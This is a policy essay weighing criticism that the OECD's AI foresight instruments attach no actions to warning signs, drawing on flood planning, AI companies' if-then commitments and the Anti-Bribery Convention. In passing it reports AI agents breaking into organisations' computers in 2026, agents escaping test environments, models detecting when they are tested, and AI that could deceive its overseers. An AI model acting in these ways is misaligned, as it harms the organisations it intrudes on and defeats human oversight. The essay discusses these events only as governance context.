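The criticism is that a government can hold scenario workshops, publish the results and record AI incidents without committing to act when a danger appears. This is largely true of the OECD's AI instruments, none of which links a particular warning sign to a particular action. But firm commitments wouldn't necessarily have worked better. AI companies and legislators have tried some, and several were weakened or became outdated within three years.

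### Who makes the criticism

The strongest form of the criticism is that foresight can make inaction easier. A minister asked what the government is doing about dangerous AI can point to a workshop, a report and a database. Each took work, but none obliges the minister to act at any particular moment. If a danger appears, the minister can commission another exercise to find out what it means. A government with a busy foresight unit could then be in a worse position than one without, because it looks prepared without having committed to act.

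Most criticism of this kind is about foresight in general. De Vito and Radaelli (2023), in *Another brick in the wall?*, warn that organisations may come to treat foresight as a set of tools or an extra administrative step. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs believes most governments keep foresight separate from their planning, and attributes this to the design of their institutions rather than a lack of tools.

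Morrison is blunter in *The future isn't evidence until you*, writing that organisations produce impressive scenario reports, "And then…nothing changes." He is promoting his own planning method as the solution, so he has a reason to emphasise the problem. But he is drawing on a May 2026 article by the researchers Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni, who also found a gap between what foresight produces and what governments do. One reason, according to a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), is that a narrative scenario may not translate into any immediate policy.

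Criticism of the OECD itself is milder, and some of it comes from inside the organisation. *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, an OPSI paper by Monteiro and Dal Borgo (2023), repeats an earlier OECD finding that governments lack "the use of foresight" more than they lack useful foresight. OPSI found the same impact gap in Finland. Outside the OECD, Science|Business called the 2024 framework "rather high-level and abstract". Neither goes as far as the full criticism. Monteiro and Dal Borgo want governments to do more foresight and connect it better to decisions, and the journalist was describing a single document. The case against the OECD's AI work therefore depends mainly on what the OECD's instruments require.

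### How often foresight changes decisions

Nobody seems to know how often foresight changes a government's decisions. Researchers who looked for evidence found few evaluations of foresight exercises and no reliable figure for the share that made a difference.

In the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), one of the most thorough reviews of the evidence, RAND researchers examined 52 studies of scenario planning and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for it. Only one study had measured whether organisations that used scenarios performed better. It found that companies using them tended to have higher profits in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. But well-run companies may be more likely to use scenarios, and a water company's profits are weak evidence of whether a ministry would act on a warning.

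The review also found some good effects on individuals. At workshops for a Californian water agency, for example, managers and others came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond.

It also finds that managers may reject a scenario if it identifies a threat they have no workable way to address. This is a problem for anyone working on extreme AI risks, because an official who reads that an AI system could deceive everyone overseeing it may well put the document aside if their department can do nothing about it. Meyer, in *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, wants analysts to tell decision-makers more about what they can do today, partly to reduce "warning fatigue". If he is right, attaching an action to a warning would also make officials more likely to pay attention to it.

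The way governments evaluate foresight makes this criticism hard to test. The UK government's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments* (2021) reports that Canada's federal foresight unit judges its influence by asking users how much they value its work and by counting the requests it receives. These measures show whether officials like foresight, but not whether it changed their decisions. In its summary of the same project, the UK government acknowledged that there was little evidence about the impact of foresight. Harper's review of national foresight programmes for the British innovation foundation Nesta also found limited evidence of effects on policy, although the evaluations gave some support to the idea that foresight helps governments set priorities and reach consensus.

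Some foresight exercises have succeeded. *Navigating Strategic Foresight in public administrations*, from EIPA, a European training institute for officials, cites a 1999 United States Coast Guard exercise. Participants chose four uncertainties, including whether the economy would be strong or weak and whether threats to American society would be high or low. They used the resulting scenarios to develop strategies that would work in very different conditions.

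Spain's government foresight office spent more than a year and over 40 workshops on a report called "Spain 2050". The government sent printed copies to more than 300 senior officials, and its legislative agenda later included similar approaches. According to Monteiro and Dal Borgo, the office attributes this to its close work with all the cabinet offices. This may be true, but the office was judging its own success, and a report written with cabinet offices is likely to resemble what the cabinet was already planning.

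In both cases, people who would later have to act helped do the foresight. The OECD can't easily arrange this, because it writes for ministries in dozens of countries and most of their officials will see only the finished report.

Even a government that acts on foresight may not sustain its reforms. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy and Malta* praises Lithuania's social security ministry for sticking to a childcare reform for four years, but adds that how much longer the reform lasts will depend on public influence and demand. A commitment is supposed to prevent this by making it harder for the next minister to change course.

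### Nordmann's objection to speculative futures

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann has nearly the opposite worry, that people act too readily on imagined futures. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, describing a type of argument that begins with a technology that might one day exist and ends with a demand for attention now. In the course of the argument, people stop treating the technology as merely possible.

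One of his examples is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop people from ageing, withholding the treatment might be comparable to murder. But some enthusiasts went on to suggest that anyone who questions research into ageing today is complicit in murder, even though the research may never succeed.

Nordmann thinks this reasoning is bad and also wasteful, because ethical concern is scarce and attention given to immortality is not available for existing problems, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic. The same could happen with AI. An official who spends a month on superintelligence can't spend it on an algorithm that is wrongly accusing people of benefit fraud.

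Nordmann later turned to anticipatory governance itself in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He points out that new technologies change people's values, so judging a future technology by our own values is paternalistic towards the people who will live with it. He also thinks that anticipation encourages the illusion that anyone can control history. He does not object to being prepared, and thinks firefighters should train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station, because similar accidents have happened in the world as we know it. But looking too hard at the future can distract people from the present. Energy experts waiting for scientific breakthroughs, for instance, failed to notice the spread of fracking, which was an old idea.

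David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University who helped develop anticipatory governance, replied that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate today's injustices. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), he defines the term, much as the OECD does, as a capacity to manage new technologies in time. People can build such a capacity without knowing what the future will be like, so much of Nordmann's objection does not apply to anticipatory governance defined this way.

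Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining Nordmann's arguments one by one. He accepts that they count against treating the future as something to be known or controlled, but he thinks they strengthen the case for exercises in which people question one another's ideas about which futures are plausible and desirable.

Guston's reply is a good defence of looking ahead, but governments can't use it to decide how to divide their attention. It also leaves anticipatory governance open to the criticism about process, because if the aim is to build a capacity, a government can claim success without ever having used it.

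Events since 2007 have made Nordmann's argument harder to apply to AI. One of his examples of bad reasoning was the idea that if machines gained more agency, governments would need to change their criminal codes to hold machines responsible. By 2026, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and Europeans were debating which of these cases the law covered. The debate was about companies' duties rather than machines' guilt, so Nordmann was not simply wrong. But there was a reporting duty to debate only because the European Union had legislated before the break-ins. Another of his examples, an age of abundance brought about by molecular manufacturing, still hasn't arrived, and it would have been difficult in 2007 to say which of the two deserved an official's time.

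The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* proposes a compromise: concentrating on the "technological horizon", roughly the worlds that people can reliably envision by projecting forward from today's technology and institutions. In 2025, that horizon would have included escapes from test environments but probably not a society run by superintelligent machines, although a late response to that kind of outcome would do the most harm.

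Nordmann accepts some conditional warnings, such as the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. He accepts this one because it leads people to ask whether the trends are continuing and what could stop them. A policy with a trigger has the same advantage. The government describes a possible danger and agrees in advance what it would do and which measurable sign would make it act. Nordmann's criticism therefore applies much less to a well-designed trigger than to a scenario that someone uses to demand a new policy today.

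### What the OECD's instruments require

The table compares the OECD's AI instruments with its Anti-Bribery Convention, a 1997 treaty. It also includes the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD developed at the G7's request. The framework lets organisations that develop or use advanced AI publish reports on how they manage risks.

| Instrument | Who has a duty | To do what | On what signal | By when | Consequence of doing nothing |
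|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Recommendation | Adhering governments, politically | Do their utmost to carry out the principles | None | No deadline for governments; an OECD report by 2029 | Possible criticism in reviews; an obstacle for countries that want to join |
| Recommendation on agile regulation | Adhering governments, politically | Monitor and revise rules | New evidence, not specified | No deadline for governments; an OECD report was due by October 2026 | As above |
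| 2024 framework | Nobody | 22 suggested actions | None | None | None |
| Incident monitor and capability indicators | Nobody | Nothing | They supply signals but have no thresholds | None | None |
| 2026 scenarios, foresight toolkit and sandbox toolkit | Nobody | Suggested methods and topics for planning | None | None | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | Describe how they manage AI risks | None | Any time; by 15 January 2027 for the next OECD analysis | None |
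| Anti-Bribery Convention | Member governments, legally | Make bribing foreign officials a crime and enforce the law | Evidence of an offence | From when the treaty takes effect in each country | Published criticism and repeated reviews |

The critics' best evidence is that the OECD has not connected its instruments that supply signals about AI to those that recommend actions.

Hiroshima reporting comes closest to putting pressure on AI developers. In *Inside AI risk management*, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) analysed 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in all of 2025. The new form combines tick-box answers with written explanations, which makes it easier to compare organisations and notice when one lacks a common safeguard. But an organisation with poor safeguards can avoid the comparison by not submitting a report.

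The OECD could link signals to actions in a modest way without a treaty. For example, its members could agree that if the monitor records three cases of AI agents escaping from tests within a year, the Digital Policy Committee will meet within 60 days. Each government would then have to explain what access it has to companies' test records. This would not stop an escaped agent, but it would require governments to respond.

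### Plans that join signals to actions

Flood planners have a method for making such connections, called "dynamic adaptive policy pathways", which the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013. Planners first decide what a policy has to achieve, such as keeping the yearly chance of a flood below a certain level. They list the available measures and work out the conditions under which each would no longer meet that goal. They then map the possible routes from one measure to the next. The government starts on one route, watches a set of indicators and switches to another route before its current measure fails.

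Under minimax regret, a government chooses a single policy in advance for all the scenarios. With adaptive pathways, it can begin cheaply and do more later, if it notices in time that more is needed.

London's flood defences are the best-known example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from storm surges since 1982. England's Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but made the plan adaptable to a rise of 2.7 metres. Options for later in the century include improving the barrier and building a new one further downstream.

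The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, the flow of the river and the condition of the defences. It reviews them every five years and the whole plan every ten. One useful threshold is about 50 barrier closures a year, because engineers need time for maintenance between closures. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river, not because the sea had risen. The agency therefore had to understand the cause before treating the number as a sign that the barrier was reaching its limit.

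Planners also have to allow for lead time, the years between a decision and a finished defence. Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that the present defences will be adequate until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, that it rises by 8 millimetres a year and that a new barrier takes 25 years to plan and build. The sea will rise another 20 centimetres during the work, so the government has to decide by the time the rise reaches 40 centimetres. If the sea is rising twice as fast, it will rise 40 centimetres during the work, and the government has to decide by the time the rise reaches 20 centimetres.

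In 2023 the agency updated the plan and brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also wants a decision by 2040 on what to do about the barrier, so that the chosen solution can be working by 2070. The plan can't force a future government to pay for this, and reaching a threshold doesn't automatically start construction. But everyone involved knows which decision is due and roughly when, and a minister who puts it off will have to do so in public.

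The same calculation gives alarming results for AI. Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI systems can complete software tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, and passing the law takes two years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would become about 100 times longer in those two years, so the government would have to begin when the horizon was about 1.6 hours. The leading models passed that level around the middle of 2025. At the same rate, the horizon would grow from the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026 to 167 hours in less than ten months.

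A long time horizon isn't a danger in itself, and the trend may not last. But the example shows why a government that waits for a clear signal before drafting a law will probably be too late. It would do better to pass a law in advance, with powers that take effect when someone confirms the signal. It could also choose measures with a short lead time, such as inspections.

This kind of planning is harder for AI than for the Thames. Sea level changes slowly and anyone can measure it, whereas outsiders lack much of the evidence about AI models, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Engineers also know fairly well how high the water has to be before it comes over a wall, but no one knows as well how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it.

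### If-then commitments by AI companies

AI companies have nevertheless tried to set thresholds. In an if-then commitment, a company says it will take certain precautions if its models gain a certain dangerous ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

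Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first well-known policy of this kind, in September 2023. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped this promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

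Some firm commitments remain. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several that apply whatever competitors do. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its existing level of protection on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it promises to pursue the relevant goals it has set itself in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap.

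On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it.

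Declaring the threshold early was sensible for the same reason that London has to choose its next barrier decades before it needs one. But the action that followed was weak. Under the terms GovAI describes, Anthropic had to work towards its own goals but could keep training more capable models. The original promise might not have led to a pause either, since it applied only if the company could not show that a model was safe. But it would have forced the company to answer whether it could show this before continuing.

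Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is good. This is a fair criticism of any company that judges its own compliance, though a little too harsh on this policy. The commitments on weapons are specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company breaks them. The announcement in November also had more legal force than the policy, because investors can sue over a false statement in an S-1.

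Anthropic's defenders can reply that flexible policies let a company learn. Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision is useful if each change corrects a mistake. But if the same company sets the threshold, tests whether it has been crossed, chooses the response and can rewrite all of these, it can drop a promise whenever it wants.

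Companies can also act without a trigger. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the break-ins of 2026, apparently in response to the break-ins and not because a model had crossed a published threshold. But without a commitment, outsiders can't know in advance whether anyone will act, or for how long.

Anthropic's experience partly supports the OECD's critics, because it shows how little a threshold achieves when the action attached to it is weak. It also shows why governments can't leave commitments to companies. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, a threshold has to apply to competitors too, and only governments can arrange that.

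### How soft standards become law

The OECD's defenders can point out that standards without legal force sometimes become law. The clearest case is the OECD's definition of an AI system, because the European Union put a very similar one into the AI Act in 2024. Wording that began in a non-binding Recommendation therefore helps determine whether the act and its fines apply to a company's product.

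The OECD's definition of AI has influenced European law, but a definition only determines what a law covers. European legislators decided which uses of AI to ban, what companies must report and how large the fines should be. They could have used the same definition in a law that required almost nothing. Its adoption is therefore good evidence that the OECD can help governments write compatible laws, but weak evidence that its work leads them to make commitments.

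The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, also used the OECD's definition in its AI convention, a treaty it opened for signature in September 2024. Two years later, Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, was still urging governments to ratify it so that it could enter into force. A definition can spread quickly from one text to another even when the duties attached to it take years to become binding.

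Some soft standards have even less effect. One example is the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on neurotechnology, a field that includes devices that read brain signals. Five years later, Science|Business found very few laws on the subject, although governments had issued plenty of guidelines and declarations. Chile had added "neurorights" to its constitution, but its science minister said the government was still working out how to enforce them.

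A stronger reply is that the OECD has produced binding commitments before. In 1994 its Council adopted a non-binding Recommendation against bribing foreign officials. Three years later, governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which entered into force in 1999 and requires its members, now more than 40, to make foreign bribery a crime. Officials from other member countries examine each country's laws and how well it enforces them, then publish a report that the country can't veto.

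These reviews can influence national law. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia. The treaty's working group criticised Britain sharply and repeatedly for its outdated bribery laws, and Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. The scandal had also caused anger at home, so the reform can't be attributed to the OECD alone. But a British minister had to answer specific complaints from other governments, which no minister has to do under the 2024 framework for emerging technologies.

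Even the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, a binding treaty, has no court or fines for a government that ignores it. In February 2025, President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, and the Justice Department resumed it four months later under narrower guidelines. A binding treaty makes it more embarrassing for a powerful government to change its mind, but doesn't stop it from doing so.

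The bribery treaty shows that the OECD can produce commitments, so the lack of them in its AI work is a choice by its members. It is less clear that they could repeat the success. The United States had banned its own companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977 and wanted the same rule for their competitors. This gave it a strong commercial reason to push for a treaty, which still took 20 years. Countries with leading AI companies may instead see a treaty as a handicap. China, which has some of the strongest competitors, is not an OECD member, although non-members can join OECD treaties, and several joined the bribery treaty.

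Governments also agreed on what a bribe was, but they don't agree on which AI abilities are dangerous enough to require action. The OECD might therefore do better to start with a narrow and fairly clear duty, such as telling other governments within a few days when an AI agent breaks into a computer system abroad.

### Commitments that age badly

Another reply is that firm commitments about a fast-changing technology can soon be wrong. Computing-power thresholds are an example. Legislators wanted a simple way to identify the most capable AI models before anyone had tested them, so they used the number of operations needed to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden had used the same number in a 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic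 risk above a lower threshold of 10^25.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. He attributed most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms. If California counts operations the same way Anthropic does, its law for the most advanced models could miss several of them only a year after it passed.

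This supports the OECD's preference for rules that governments can revise, but it is not a good argument for having no commitments, because a government without a threshold to correct may not notice that it needs a rule. The problem is that legislators used computing power as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, and the relationship between the two changed, as they had expected. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and add a model to the list because of its abilities, even if the model falls below the threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year from 2027.

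Basing triggers on direct tests of abilities instead of computing power would help, but tests also become outdated, as METR found when its tasks became too easy for models. Any trigger for AI will probably need a review date and a second signal, such as a serious incident or an inspector's judgement, in case the first stops working.

Governments also have to decide what happens while they replace a failed measure. If the rule lapses until they agree on a new one, companies benefit from delay. Applying the stricter requirements to every leading developer in the meantime would be better. The companies, which know most about how to measure their models, would then have a reason to help find a replacement quickly.
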